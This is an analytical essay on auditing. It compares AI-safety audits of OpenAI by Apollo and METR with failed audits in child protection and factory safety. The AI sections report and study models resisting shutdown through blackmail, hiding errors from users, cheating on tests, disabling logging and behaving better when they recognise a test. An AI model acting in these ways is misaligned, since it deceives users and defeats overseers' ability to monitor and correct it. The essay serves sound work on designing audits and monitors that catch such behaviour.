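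They also admit that choosing the right level for a given purpose is complex. A good starting point seems to be why the audit's reader distrusts the developer. OpenAI's researchers have little reason to deceive Goodfire about a training run they want it to help repair, so Goodfire risks little by trusting them. A customer who thinks a developer is honest but disorganised may need AAL-2, because the developer's staff could unknowingly hand over an incomplete list of systems. A government that suspects a developer of concealing a dangerous model needs AAL-4, which no auditor can currently provide. Stating its purpose clearly would still help that government, if only by showing that current audits are inadequate for it.

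The levels describe what auditors examine and assume, but they don't measure how often auditors find problems. A careless team with AAL-2 access could miss a gap that a better team would have found with AAL-1 access.

### A vague mandate and four named claims

The companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess their safety practices. They could fulfil that promise with an auditor who confirms that a safety committee meets every month, or with one who spends a year trying to steal the model weights. The pledge, as NPR describes it, doesn't specify which kind of audit is required, so each company and the auditor it picks have to decide. OpenAI has begun to do this, and says its agreements with the four assessors are partly a way to meet its commitments under the accord.

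Apollo's part of that work is much more specific than the pledge. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (Apollo Research, 2026) starts from the question of whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. Apollo chose this question because people use "scheming", its usual term for the covert pursuit of unintended goals, to mean several different things. It then set out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, about training, testing, internal use and the detection of subversive reasoning. Its pilot at OpenAI tests versions of these claims.

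The claims depend on one another. Tests that find no subversion are reassuring only if the model didn't realise it was being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI that found models may behave differently when they realise they are being tested. Records of internal use help because they show the model doing real work. But a record with no sign of subversion is weak evidence if nobody could have detected subversive reasoning. If auditors test each claim separately, readers can see which part of the argument has failed and which other parts fail with it.

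Small changes of wording matter too. Apollo's October proposal says that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the terms that Mowshowitz reproduces say it "would be detectable". A developer could satisfy the later version even if its monitor missed the reasoning every time, as long as a careful person would spot it in the records. The change may just be loose drafting, since the same announcement says that Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect such behaviour. The October text also says that strong tests suggest the model has no propensity for subversion. The pilot's version says only that the tests don't elicit it, which is easier to check but supports a weaker conclusion.

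### What would refute a claim?

A claim is only worth auditing if evidence could show it to be false. One example is the claim that training did not incentivise subversion. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's behaviour, and behaviour that scores well becomes more common. The claim is false if subversive behaviour earned higher scores because it was subversive, or because it helped the model reach another goal that the scorer rewarded.

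Suppose a model can switch off the tool that logs its actions during a programming task. It does so in 30 of 1,000 recorded attempts, and those attempts score 0.9 on average, against 0.6 for the others. The higher scores are a strong lead, but the model might have switched off the logger only when it was already close to a good solution. To check, the auditor could run the same solutions with the logger on and off. They might score higher with it off because the logger slows the program down and the scorer rewards speed. In that case, training has rewarded the model for escaping oversight. The auditor could also compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, to see whether the behaviour became more common.

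This would refute the claim even if the finished model never touched a logger in a test. A single attempt to disable the logger that earned a score of zero would not refute it. During internal use, however, a single attempt would refute the claim that models have never attempted subversion. Apollo Research suggests that outsiders who assess training should examine checkpoints, recorded attempts, practice environments, scoring signals, example data and how the developer responded to warning signs.

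Confirming the claim that training never rewarded subversion is harder. If subversion occurs in a share *r* of attempts, the chance that a random sample of *n* attempts contains none is (1 − *r*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*. So an auditor who reads 3,000 attempts and finds no subversion can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. In a training run with ten million attempts, there could still be almost 10,000 cases, and the calculation assumes that the auditor recognises subversion every time. The auditor can honestly report this upper limit, but not that training never rewarded subversion.

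According to UA.News, OpenAI has published a finding that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An auditor would want to follow this up. Whether it refutes the claim depends on whether training rewarded the notes and whether hiding errors from users counts as subverting the developer's controls. Apollo and OpenAI would do well to agree on that definition before they look at the evidence, because afterwards either could adjust it to suit the result.

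Apollo's earlier work shows how an audit's question affects its conclusion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* summarises its pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which compared the model with recent OpenAI models. Apollo found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than they did. This finding helps someone who already accepts the older models' risk decide whether to replace them, but it gives no reason to think that the risk from any of the models is low. The four claims are meant to support a conclusion that doesn't depend on such a comparison.

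Apollo's four claims are still narrow because they concern only one kind of unintended behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to cover misuse by people, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Even if all four of Apollo's claims are true, someone might still be able to steal OpenAI's model weights.

### Who chooses the claims?

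Critics of OpenAI's programme think it leaves too much of this choice to the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what assessors investigate. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained to Boise State Public Radio that the assessors' access has "very narrow scopes".

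The worry applies to any audit based on claims. Suppose a developer could make 20 claims about its safety and knows that 5 of them are false. It asks an auditor to check 10 of the true ones. Even an auditor who detects every false claim will confirm all 10, and a reader who takes them for a fair sample will think the other 10 are probably true, when half of them are false. The auditor's skill can't correct this, because the bias comes from the developer's choice of claims.

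It is less clear that OpenAI selected Apollo's claims in this way. Apollo published its list on 1 October, more than six weeks before OpenAI announced the agreement, and presented it as something every frontier developer should be able to support. The two organisations had worked together before, so OpenAI may have influenced the list, but the claims don't look chosen to be easy to pass, because "never attempted" is a demanding standard. OpenAI's influence is easier to see in the limits on access. UA.News reports that access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set evaluation periods, so a developer could agree to have a demanding claim checked and still exclude the model that would fail the check.

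METR's agreement also gives the auditor freedom within limits. The terms that Mowshowitz reproduces confine METR's first alignment assessment to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run and the agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. The largest run is a sensible place to look, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed.

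Defenders of claim-based audits can reply that an auditor need not accept the developer's list as final. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for choosing reasonable methods. If Apollo examined monitoring and found that nobody answers alarms at night, it could add a claim about response times and test it.

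How well this reply works depends on the contract. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, OpenAI holds that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. An agreed scope stops the company from withdrawing a question once the answer looks bad, and it stops the auditor from searching until something turns up. But an auditor who wants to add a claim halfway through may then have to ask the company for permission. A contract could address this by reserving part of the audit team's time for questions that arise during the work, with access on the same terms.

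Apollo's pilot includes one of the safeguards that defenders point to, since its two reports will list questions Apollo couldn't assess. If OpenAI withholds the records of one training run, readers can learn that the conclusion doesn't cover that run. The list only helps with questions Apollo thought to ask.

A vaguer mandate wouldn't solve the selection problem. A developer that agrees to an assessment of its "safety practices" still controls which systems the auditor sees, and readers have no list of claims to check for gaps. Anyone who reads Apollo's four claims can see that none of them concerns whether staff would act on a warning. Open-ended work can still find problems that nobody thought to put into a claim, and the Frontier Model Forum's members may combine it with checks of specific claims.

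It would also help if someone other than the auditee drew up a minimum list of claims. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* could be a starting point, but Apollo would gain work if its own list were adopted, so it shouldn't make the final decision on what the list includes. A regulator or standards body could ask every frontier developer to let an auditor test each claim or explain publicly why it refuses. The developer in the example above could still decline to submit its 5 false claims, but readers would then see that it had left them out.

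## What happened when social services were audited without clear aims?

An auditor needs a criterion, and a good one is hard to find in social work. In *The impact of audit on social work practice* (2004), Eileen Munro argued that the nature of the profession's knowledge made it particularly difficult to audit. An auditor in a pharmacy can compare each dose with an accepted dose, but when a social worker visits a bruised toddler and has to decide whether to believe a plausible explanation, the auditor has no accepted answer to compare that decision with.

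British governments nevertheless wanted public services to be accountable, and the Audit Commission, which oversaw audits of local services, aimed to improve them. These audits therefore had an aim, but Munro worried about how auditors pursued it. Making social work auditable risked reducing it to a simplistic description, with auditors checking outputs (what a service does) and paying little attention to outcomes (what happens to the people it serves).

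Suppose one team of social workers finishes 95 of 100 first assessments within seven days, and another finishes 75. Over the next year, 12 of the first team's children suffer another injury, against 6 of the second team's. An auditor who counts met deadlines will rate the first team higher. The second team may be slower because it asks more questions, or the first team may have the more dangerous families. To find out, someone would have to compare children who faced similar risks at the start and follow them for a year. Munro thought audit could be highly constructive if it used research methods like this, because it would then produce evidence of whether services were effective as well as efficient.

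Her article warned of a danger but did not measure how much harm audits had done. The pattern she feared does occur, as in the South African hospitals that met far more accreditation standards without clearly giving better care.

### A "good" rating in Haringey

Peter Connelly died in Haringey, north London, in August 2007, aged 17 months. He had been on the council's child protection register, which listed about 200 children, since the previous December. Social workers, health staff and police had seen him about 60 times. A court later convicted his mother, her boyfriend and a lodger of causing or allowing his death.

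Three months after he died, Ofsted, the national inspectorate for schools and children's services, published its annual assessment of the council. It concluded that Haringey "delivers a good service for children and young people".

The High Court judgment *Shoesmith, R (on the application of) v Ofsted & Ors* (Foskett, 2010) describes in detail how Ofsted worked. Sharon Shoesmith, the director of children's services, brought the case after she lost her job following a later inspection. An Ofsted witness told the court that annual assessments were largely paper exercises. Inspectors used the findings of the most recent full inspection and performance indicators they calculated from the council's own data. They sometimes met council staff to clarify a point, but did no fieldwork. One indicator was the share of first assessments completed within seven working days, the kind of output Munro had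 in mind.

If the council's figures were wrong, the assessment's rating would probably be wrong too. The assessment also drew on the previous inspection, from 2006, so it could repeat that inspection's mistakes. The two favourable reports therefore did not independently confirm each other.

The figures did turn out to be misleading. *Inspecting the inspectors* (Littlemore, 2008) reports an example that Christine Gilbert, then the chief inspector, gave MPs. Haringey had counted each social worker's cases by family instead of by child, so a social worker responsible for 30 children in 10 families would have only 10 cases.

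Gilbert said that Haringey had misled her inspectors. This explanation was convenient for Ofsted and may be incomplete. Counting by family is a reasonable way to show how many homes a social worker has to visit. If Ofsted had not told councils which count it wanted, the undefined criterion was partly at fault. An inspector could also have found the discrepancy by asking a few social workers how many children they were responsible for.

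### Five examinations of the same council

Besides Ofsted, an independent consultant also examined Haringey. In September 2007 the council's chief executive commissioned the consultant, Margaret Doe, to audit its child protection cases, and she gave the council a second report the following spring. The table draws on Foskett and Littlemore.

| Date | Examination | Main evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
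| 2006 | Joint inspection by Ofsted and others | A visit to the council | Child protection is "adequate" |
| November 2007 | Doe's first audit | 45 children's files, chosen at random | Good social work in general, but many files lack supervision notes |
| November 2007 | Ofsted's annual assessment | The council's figures and the 2006 findings | The service is "good" |
| May 2008 | Doe's second report | Mostly written material, with no interviews of key staff | Progress is "tangible, clear and unequivocal" |
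| December 2008 | Emergency joint inspection | A week of observation, file reading and interviews | "Devastating", in the words of the minister responsible |

Doe's first audit is the most informative comparison with Ofsted's rating because the two appeared at about the same time. She found regular supervision in only 16% of the files, while 49% had some notes from a supervisor, often minimal, and 35% had none. Files without signs of supervision also lacked clear plans for the child. With only 45 files, the 35% figure has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but even at the low end about one file in five had no supervision notes. Ofsted's assessment, quoted in Coe's opinion piece *Debate*, described the council's management of these services as good.

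Reading the files therefore revealed a weakness that the annual assessment had missed. But Doe's overall verdict was favourable. She praised the managers and described the social work as good. A councillor who read only her summary might have been as reassured as one who read only Ofsted's rating.

Doe's second report instead assessed how far Haringey council had put Lord Laming's recommendations into practice. Laming had made them in 2003 after an inquiry into the death of Victoria Climbié, an eight-year-old girl who had also been known to Haringey's social workers. Doe relied mainly on documents, and her conclusion was much more favourable than the details of her first audit. She did both audits, so a difference in competence can't explain the contrast. The council may have improved in those six months, but it is at least as likely that the better result came from the new question and weaker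 evidence.

### How much did purpose matter?

Ofsted's inspections had a written purpose, but it was very broad. Until April 2007, inspectors on a joint inspection generally covered services for all the children in an area and made 36 main judgements, on subjects ranging from health to economic well-being, so they had to divide their attention between child protection and everything else. Ofsted then narrowed the inspections to the most vulnerable children and weak services, which suggests it saw a problem with the earlier scope. However, this does not show that inspectors with a narrower scope in 2006 would have reached a different verdict on Haringey.

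The emergency inspection of 2008 had a muddled purpose, which makes it a difficult case for the view that a clear purpose comes first. The government ordered it the day after the trial ended and wanted a report in 19 days, although earlier joint inspections had taken about five months. On the Sunday before fieldwork began, a senior Ofsted official was still asking the government whether it wanted an inspection of the service or an investigation of Peter's death. Inspectors also believed that the minister had forbidden them to give the council any feedback before he received the report, though his department later told the court that he had not.

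Despite this, the inspectors found serious failings. They planned to spend Monday watching the office that received new referrals, Tuesday reading case files, and the rest of the week interviewing people. Although the inspection was hurried and its remit confused, a week of fieldwork apparently found more than an orderly paper exercise. But the council's own review of Peter's case had already described failings, and everyone expected the inspectors to find more, which gave them an advantage.

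The case that training was the missing condition is weaker. The inspector who led the 2006 visit had a background in education, and after the trial the minister asked for inspectors with specialist experience of child protection. An experienced social worker might well have asked better questions in 2006. But the same inspector was deputy leader of the 2008 inspection, so her background alone can't explain why the two inspections differed. Nobody appears to have tested what a team of specialists would have found.

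The best-supported explanation for the 2007 rating is Ofsted's method, which relied on figures from the councils being assessed. Gilbert conceded that the assessment had been misleading and told MPs that "you can't just rely on the data", according to Klaushofer (2008), in *False children's services data is not common, says Ofsted chief*. Ofsted had reason for caution before any of this became public, because its own national summary, *Annual performance assessment (APA) 2007 report on outcomes*, warned that too many councils lacked rigorous systems for monitoring the quality of their work.

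### Other explanations

The 2007 rating may have been too kind, but the 2008 verdict may also have been too harsh. By the end of November 2008, a newspaper petition to sack Shoesmith and the social workers involved had 1.2 million signatures. The Independent's *Ofsted are accused of changing Haringey report* describes a whistleblower's claim that Ofsted had first intended its annual assessment for 2008 to be favourable, then secretly lowered the grades. Ofsted denied this. According to Family Law, it said that it had suspended the assessment in November and that new inspectors had started again after the emergency inspection, without any pressure to lower the rating. Foskett had to decide whether the officials had acted fairly, and he stated explicitly that he was not ruling on whether the emergency inspection's conclusions were accurate.

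Haringey may also have been fairly typical. Nearly half of its social workers came from temporary staffing agencies, and when an MP asked whether this should have alarmed the inspectors, Gilbert replied that it was not uncommon in London. According to the BBC, in 2007 Ofsted gave 70% of the children's services it assessed a rating of good or better for keeping children safe. So "good" might have accurately described how Haringey compared with other councils but still been a poor guide to whether its children were safe.

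Peter's death alone is not strong evidence against the inspectors. His mother deceived the authorities, she and the others hid the boyfriend's presence in the home, and a doctor who saw him two days before his death did not identify his broken spine. If inspectors had read the files of 20 children chosen at random from the 200 on the register, they would have had a 10% chance of reading his. The 2007 rating also came too late to affect him. An earlier inspection might have led to better supervision and made it more likely that someone would notice the danger, but nobody can know whether it would have saved him.

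When ministers studied the council's review of Peter's case, they concluded that every agency involved had failed to follow official child protection procedures. An auditor who compared a sample of real cases with those procedures, step by step, might have found some of these failures in 2006 or 2007, so the case does not show that checking compliance is useless. The annual assessment could not find these failures because its inspectors looked at totals.

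### The Munro review

In June 2010 a new government asked Munro to review child protection in England. According to *The Munro Review of Child Protection*, a summary from the British Association of Social Workers, the review's central question was what helps professionals make the best judgements they can to protect a vulnerable child. In her final report, published in May 2011, Munro concluded that the system had become too bureaucratic and too focused on compliance. She wanted a system that valued and developed professional expertise and concentrated on children's safety and welfare.

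The report made 15 recommendations. The minister who presented it to Parliament accepted that well-intentioned reforms had led to a "tick-box culture" (Parallel Parliament, 2011). The UK government (2011) noted that the review, unlike earlier ones, had not been an immediate response to a particular crisis, and thought this was why it recommended less regulation instead of more.

Audits may come to measure the wrong things as rules accumulate. After a child dies, an inquiry might find that someone omitted a step. The government then makes the step compulsory, and inspectors start to check for it. Each new rule may be sensible, but completing the forms takes time that social workers could otherwise spend with families. If inspectors look only at the forms, they won't notice that loss.

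People with quite different starting points supported the review's diagnosis. Social Work Action Network's *Critical observations on the Munro Review of Child Protection* points out that the review's recommendations had much in common with those of Lord Laming's second report, from 2009. Laming's first report had helped to create the system that Munro criticised, so the overlap makes it less likely that her conclusions merely reflected her own long-held views.

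It is harder to say how much of the tick-box culture was due to audit. Social workers who had watched a newspaper campaign against named colleagues had good reason to record every step, even without inspections. Heavy caseloads would also have reduced their time with families. Munro's review was an expert's judgement about a whole system, and there was no comparable system without such audits for comparison. Its evidence that compliance had crowded out professional judgement is therefore suggestive, but it can't separate the effects of inspection from those of fear and overwork.

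In late 2008 Ofsted was already planning unannounced visits, more discussion with frontline staff and less desk-based work. It also asked the chief executives of all English councils to confirm in writing that their data were accurate. The visits could reveal errors that a council didn't know about, but the letters only gave Ofsted another assurance from the organisations it was supposed to be checking.

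### The American reviews

The Child and Family Services Reviews, which the US government uses to examine each state's child welfare services, had a clearer legal basis. A 1994 law required the federal health department to develop a system for deciding whether states met the conditions for federal funding. According to a hearing notice from the US House of Representatives, the department ran pilot reviews and issued its final rules in January 2000. The first round of visits lasted from March 2001 to March 2004.

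The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes the reviews as a way both to measure states' compliance with federal policy and to strengthen their programmes. The reviews covered children's safety, the permanence of their homes and their well-being, so they focused much more on outcomes than an audit of deadlines would. The programmes received about $7 billion a year in federal money, on the condition that states met certain federal policies.

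Reviewers visited each state and examined 50 cases chosen at random. Critics quoted by Youth Today said this was far too few, especially as all 50 came from just three counties. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also criticised the large margin of error.

To calculate the size of the problem, suppose that a state passes if its staff handled at least 45 of the 50 cases properly, and that the 50 are a simple random sample of the state's cases.

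| Share of all cases that staff handle properly | Chance that the state passes |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96% |
| 90% | 62% |
| 85% | 22% |
| 80% | 5% |

On these assumptions, the review would usually distinguish an excellent state from a poor one. But a state that exactly met a 90% standard would fail more than a third of the time, and one at 85% would pass more than a fifth of the time. A state could also move from a fail to a pass between two reviews without changing anything.

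Taking all the cases from three counties makes the result less precise, because children in the same county depend on the same managers and courts. Statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *n* is the number of cases, *m* is the average number from each county, and *ρ* measures how similar cases within a county are, from 0 (no more alike than cases from different counties) to 1 (identical). Even with a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the 50 cases give only about as much information as 28 cases from across the state. If the true share is 80%, the margin of error grows from about 11 percentage points to about 15.

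One of the critics' arguments is weaker. Mark Testa, a child welfare researcher, told Youth Today that 50 cases could not be a valid sample in a state such as California, with 90,000 children in foster care. But a random sample of 50 would be nearly as imprecise in a state with 5,000 children in care, because precision depends almost entirely on the size of the sample. The real problems are that the sample was small and was restricted to three counties.

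Whether 50 cases are too few also depends on the purpose of the review. If a mistake occurs in 10% of cases, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of 50 randomly chosen cases will contain it. A reviewer who wants to help the state improve can then investigate why it happened. But the sample would typically contain from 1 to 9 examples, too wide a range to show precisely how common the mistake was, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the programme complied.

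### Combining several measures into one score

The reviews also used statewide data, which were not limited by the small sample. For the second round, the Children's Bureau, the federal agency that runs the reviews, combined measures of how permanent and stable children's homes were into four composite scores, each with a national standard.

A composite score lets an official compare states on one number, but it can hide a trade-off. For example, a score might average the percentage of children who go home from foster care within a year and the percentage of those children who then stay home. At first, 60 of 100 children go home and 54 of them stay, so the percentages are 60 and 90 and the score is 75. The state then sends children home sooner. Now 75 go home and 60 of them stay, so the percentage who stay falls to 80, but the score rises to 77.5.

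The score has improved, and six more children have a lasting home with their families. But the number who went home and had to return to care has risen from 6 to 15. Whether the state has done better depends on how much harm a failed return does to a child. The formula weights the two percentages equally, and a manager who sees only the score won't know that anyone made that choice.

The Child Welfare League of America made a similar point about the composites (CWLA, 2005). It accepted that extra indicators could give a fuller picture of children's lives, but warned that too much emphasis on composite scores could distract from the outcomes themselves. It also wanted the government to test the indicators and composites before using them in reviews.

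The American reviews therefore mainly lacked a method suited to judging compliance. The evidence that individual verdicts could be unreliable is strong because it follows from the sample size, but the evidence that children were harmed is much weaker. The critics did not show that a wrongly failed state made worse decisions afterwards, and a state that failed by bad luck might still have fixed a real problem. The sample was probably small because of cost, since examining a case in depth takes far longer than reading a database record. A clearer statement of purpose wouldn't have paid for more reviewers, but it might have stopped officials from treating 50 cases as a precise measurement.

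### Neglect that nobody had recorded

Defenders of these audits can point out that problems go unmeasured unless someone checks for them. Before Doe read her 45 files, Haringey's managers may not have known how many children's cases lacked written supervision. Her audit was imperfect, but it gave the council a figure to act on instead of a vague worry about management.

Preparing for an inspection can also reveal neglect. Ita O'Donovan, Haringey's chief executive, told the court that she saw "great and glaring gaps" in the council's electronic records on the weekend before the emergency inspection's fieldwork began. She also described a tense conversation about a letter about an injury to a child in care, which staff had left unanswered for several months. If she was right, preparing for the inspection exposed two serious problems. Her evidence needs some caution because Shoesmith disputed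 much of it and called the account of the letter exaggerated, and because the council was defending its decision to dismiss Shoesmith.

*What's the purpose of auditing case work?*, a blog post by a children's services leader in Children & Young People Now, argues that a good case audit tells managers about the quality of practice but isn't particularly good at improving it. Social workers tend to see an audit as something done to them that leaves them with a list of corrections. The post also warns that a poor audit can convince managers that practice is better than it is. Munro had hoped that audit could improve services as well as describe them, but she thought this would take research into what works.

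Haringey's recovery was slow. In July 2009, seven months after the emergency inspection, Ofsted reported that the council had cleared a backlog of cases but still lacked enough competent staff and managers, according to the BBC's *Baby P council 'limited progress'* (2009). Years later, the council received its first "outstanding" rating, according to the BBC's *Baby P council given first 'outstanding' rating*. This is encouraging, but the rating comes from the same inspectorate that rated the service "good" in 2007. A fall in serious injuries among children the council already knew about would be better evidence that children there are safer, but such injuries are probably so rare in a single borough that a fall would take many years to detect.

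## Which audit methods find the causes of a problem?

An inspector can find that a service is failing, as in Haringey, without learning why. A diagnostic audit is meant to find the cause. In a compliance audit, an auditor who checks only that safeguards are present can miss a lot, as a fire at a clothing factory in Pakistan shows.

### A safety certificate in Karachi

On 20 August 2012, the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi received a certificate under SA8000, an international labour standard. The factory caught fire 22 days later, and more than 250 people died.

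Two inspectors visited the Karachi factory in the summer of 2012, before the fire. Its SA8000 certificate meant that it met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Zaheer (2012), in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster*, describes SA8000 as a compliance certification given after an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documents.

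Social Accountability International (SAI) wrote the standard, a related body accredited the certifiers, and the Italian company RINA issued the certificate. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA never visited the factory and subcontracted the audit to a firm without accreditation. Clean Clothes Campaign sought compensation for the victims' families, so it isn't neutral, but its description of the building comes from a federal report. The factory had no fire alarms, grids covered the windows, and managers kept both second-floor exits permanently locked. An illegal wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

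SAI also investigated the failure. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fire kills 286* (whose title gives a higher death toll than other reports), it found that the auditors had not noticed falsified documents and that the factory had denied them access to parts of the building. This is strong evidence because SAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own scheme's failings. Auditors can't tell whether a room has a usable exit without entering it, so they should have refused the certificate, or at least limited it to the areas they had seen.

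Interviews might have helped, but survivors said that managers threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors. One man who had worked there for five years told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers were installed only on the days auditors came. SA8000 requires auditors to talk to 10 to 15% of workers without the employer present, which would have been roughly 130 to 190 of the people in the building on the day of the fire. But the head of another auditing firm complained in Dawn's *Baldia factory fire, 2012* that nobody checks whether auditors do this.

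RINA maintained that the factory complied when it was audited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire, about two months later. This may be true of some defects, since a manager can lock a door in seconds, but it is harder to believe of a missing alarm system. And if the extinguishers were put out only for auditors, the audit should have been able to detect that deception.

The factory's main buyer, the German retailer KiK, had relied on other audits. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) reports that an independent firm audited the factory four times, "until no fire safety findings were left". The last of these audits was in December 2011, nine months before the fire.

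### Testing the fire exits

The standard was not especially weak, since it required "effective steps" to prevent accidents, and a factory with locked exits clearly hasn't taken them. The audit failed because its methods couldn't show whether the steps were effective. The table compares how the two kinds of audit might check the same factory.

| What the auditor checks | Compliance audit | Diagnostic audit |
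|---|---|---|
| Alarm | The inventory lists one | Set it off and ask people on every floor whether they heard it |
| Exits | The evacuation plan shows them | Hold an unannounced drill and time the last person out |
| Staff records | The files are complete | Count the people at the machines and compare |
| Earlier findings | The factory has marked them as closed | Inspect each repair and ask what caused the defect |

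An unannounced drill would probably have exposed the missing alarm and the locked exits within minutes. Comparing staff records with the number of people at work would also have shown a problem. Almost 1,300 people were in the building when the fire started, but the factory had registered only 268 with the social security fund. Informal work is common in Pakistan, so the gap might not have surprised an auditor, but it would have been a reason to distrust the factory's paperwork.

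A compliance audit is cheaper, different inspectors can apply it in much the same way, and a well-written checklist would include pushing every door. One disaster also can't show how often checklists fail, because nobody investigates the factories that pass an audit and never catch fire. But an auditor who checks only for what the auditee has learned to expect will find out little.

### Following a failure back to its cause

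An auditor could examine a developer's monitoring of its AI agents in much the same way. The auditor would first map how the safeguard should work. When an agent does something forbidden, a program must record the action, the record must reach the monitor, the monitor must raise an alarm, and a person must respond in time. If each step works 95% of the time and the steps fail independently, the safeguard works only about 81% of the time.

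The auditor then takes a random sample of real records from as complete a list as possible. If the company chooses the records, it may, even unintentionally, take them from the systems it understands best.

Next, the auditor repeats the important tests instead of accepting the company's results. Suppose the auditor stages 100 forbidden actions and follows each one through the safeguard:

| Step | Actions that get this far |
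|---|---|
| An agent takes a forbidden action | 100 |
| A program records it | 98 |
| The record reaches the monitor | 52 |
| The monitor raises an alarm | 50 |
| A person responds within ten minutes | 47 |

All the parts of the safeguard are present, so the company might pass a compliance audit. Someone who tested only the whole safeguard would learn that it fails 53 times in 100, but not what to repair. The counts show that 46 of the 53 failures happen between the recording program and the monitor. The monitor recognises 50 of the 52 actions it receives, so buying a better one would achieve almost nothing.

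The auditor should then interview staff separately, because in a group the others might agree with the most senior person. The engineer who maintains the monitor, a researcher who runs agents and the person on call at night could each draw the route from an agent's action to an alarm. If the drawings differ, the auditor can investigate the points where they disagree.

To find the cause, the auditor can trace one of the missing records from machine to machine. If the trail ends at a server that a software update disconnected, reconnecting it would close this gap. But the auditor should also ask why nobody noticed, and may find that the company has no alert for when a monitor stops receiving records. Without that alert, the next update could cause the same failure.

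How far to trace a cause depends on the question. In 2020, a Karachi court convicted two men of arson over the Ali Enterprises fire and gave four gatekeepers life sentences. Clean Clothes Campaign objects in *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures* that the verdict left out the safety failures. Arson can explain why the fire started, but someone who wants to prevent deaths in the next fire needs to know why people couldn't get out. The Italian body that mediated between RINA and the families looked at causes even further back. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, its proposed settlement, which RINA refused to sign, would have committed RINA to work towards factory audits that also covered buyers' purchasing practices. That makes sense if low prices and tight deadlines leave owners with less to spend on safety.

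Once the auditor favours an explanation, the next step is to look for evidence against it. If the update caused the missing alarms, alarms should have been normal before it, servers without the update should still raise them, and reconnecting an affected server should restore its alarms. If the number of alarms also fell on servers that never received the update, there must be another cause.

Finally, the auditor should state what remains unknown, so that readers can judge whether the missing evidence could change the conclusion. For example, the audit may not have covered one team's private servers, or the company may have deleted the records from before the update.

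### Why a good test score may not predict behaviour

Many AI audits will also rely on tests of the models themselves. Brookings' warning that access is not evidence applies here too, because a team with complete access to a model can still run a test that has little to do with the claim. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's guide for policymakers, suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. For example, if a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, its developer can't conclude from this alone that it reasons like an expert mathematician, because expert reasoning also requires abilities the problems may not test, such as common sense and adaptability.

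A safety auditor also has to ask whether a test resembled real use in the ways that matter, because a model's behaviour depends on its task, its tools and how long it runs. For example, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the Hugging Face break-in grew out of a cybersecurity test in which an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the intended way. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

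Suppose that agents cheat on 20% of impossible tasks and 0.1% of possible ones. A test with only possible tasks would give a cheating rate of 0.1%. If 35% of the tasks in real use were impossible, the agents would cheat on about 7% of all tasks, or 70 times as often. The test result would be accurate for possible tasks but a poor guide to real use. Testing one agent for an hour would also reveal little about what hundreds of agents might do together over several days.

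Tests can also exaggerate a danger. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute criticised many scheming tests because they "lack hypotheses and control conditions", according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* In one experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave models access to emails showing that a fictional user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair. But the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. They defended the experiment as a way to show people what the risks look like. The experiment shows what the model can do under pressure, but not how often it would do so in normal use. To find out whether the shutdown plan caused the threat, a researcher could run the same scenario without the plan and compare the results.

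### What if the model recognises the test?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, much as the factory in Karachi apparently put up extinguishers for its auditors. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" how models behave when they think nobody is watching.

The effect on an audit can be large. The 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*, which applies when *n* checks find no misbehaviour, assumes that every check is informative. If the model recognises a share *a* of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the others count, so

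upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour ≈ 3 / [*n*(1 − *a*)].

If the model recognises none of the 1,000 tests as tests, the limit is 0.3%. If it recognises 90% of them, the limit rises to 3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

In practice, the auditor doesn't know *a*. A model may write in its reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, but it could also recognise a test without writing this down. Apollo Research (2026) therefore recommends giving evaluators deeper access, including to models' internal workings.

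Developers can also learn what evaluators look for. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, warns that models may get better at passing tests without becoming safer in real use. An auditor can partly guard against this by writing new tests and keeping them secret, but tests that resemble the old ones may not help much.

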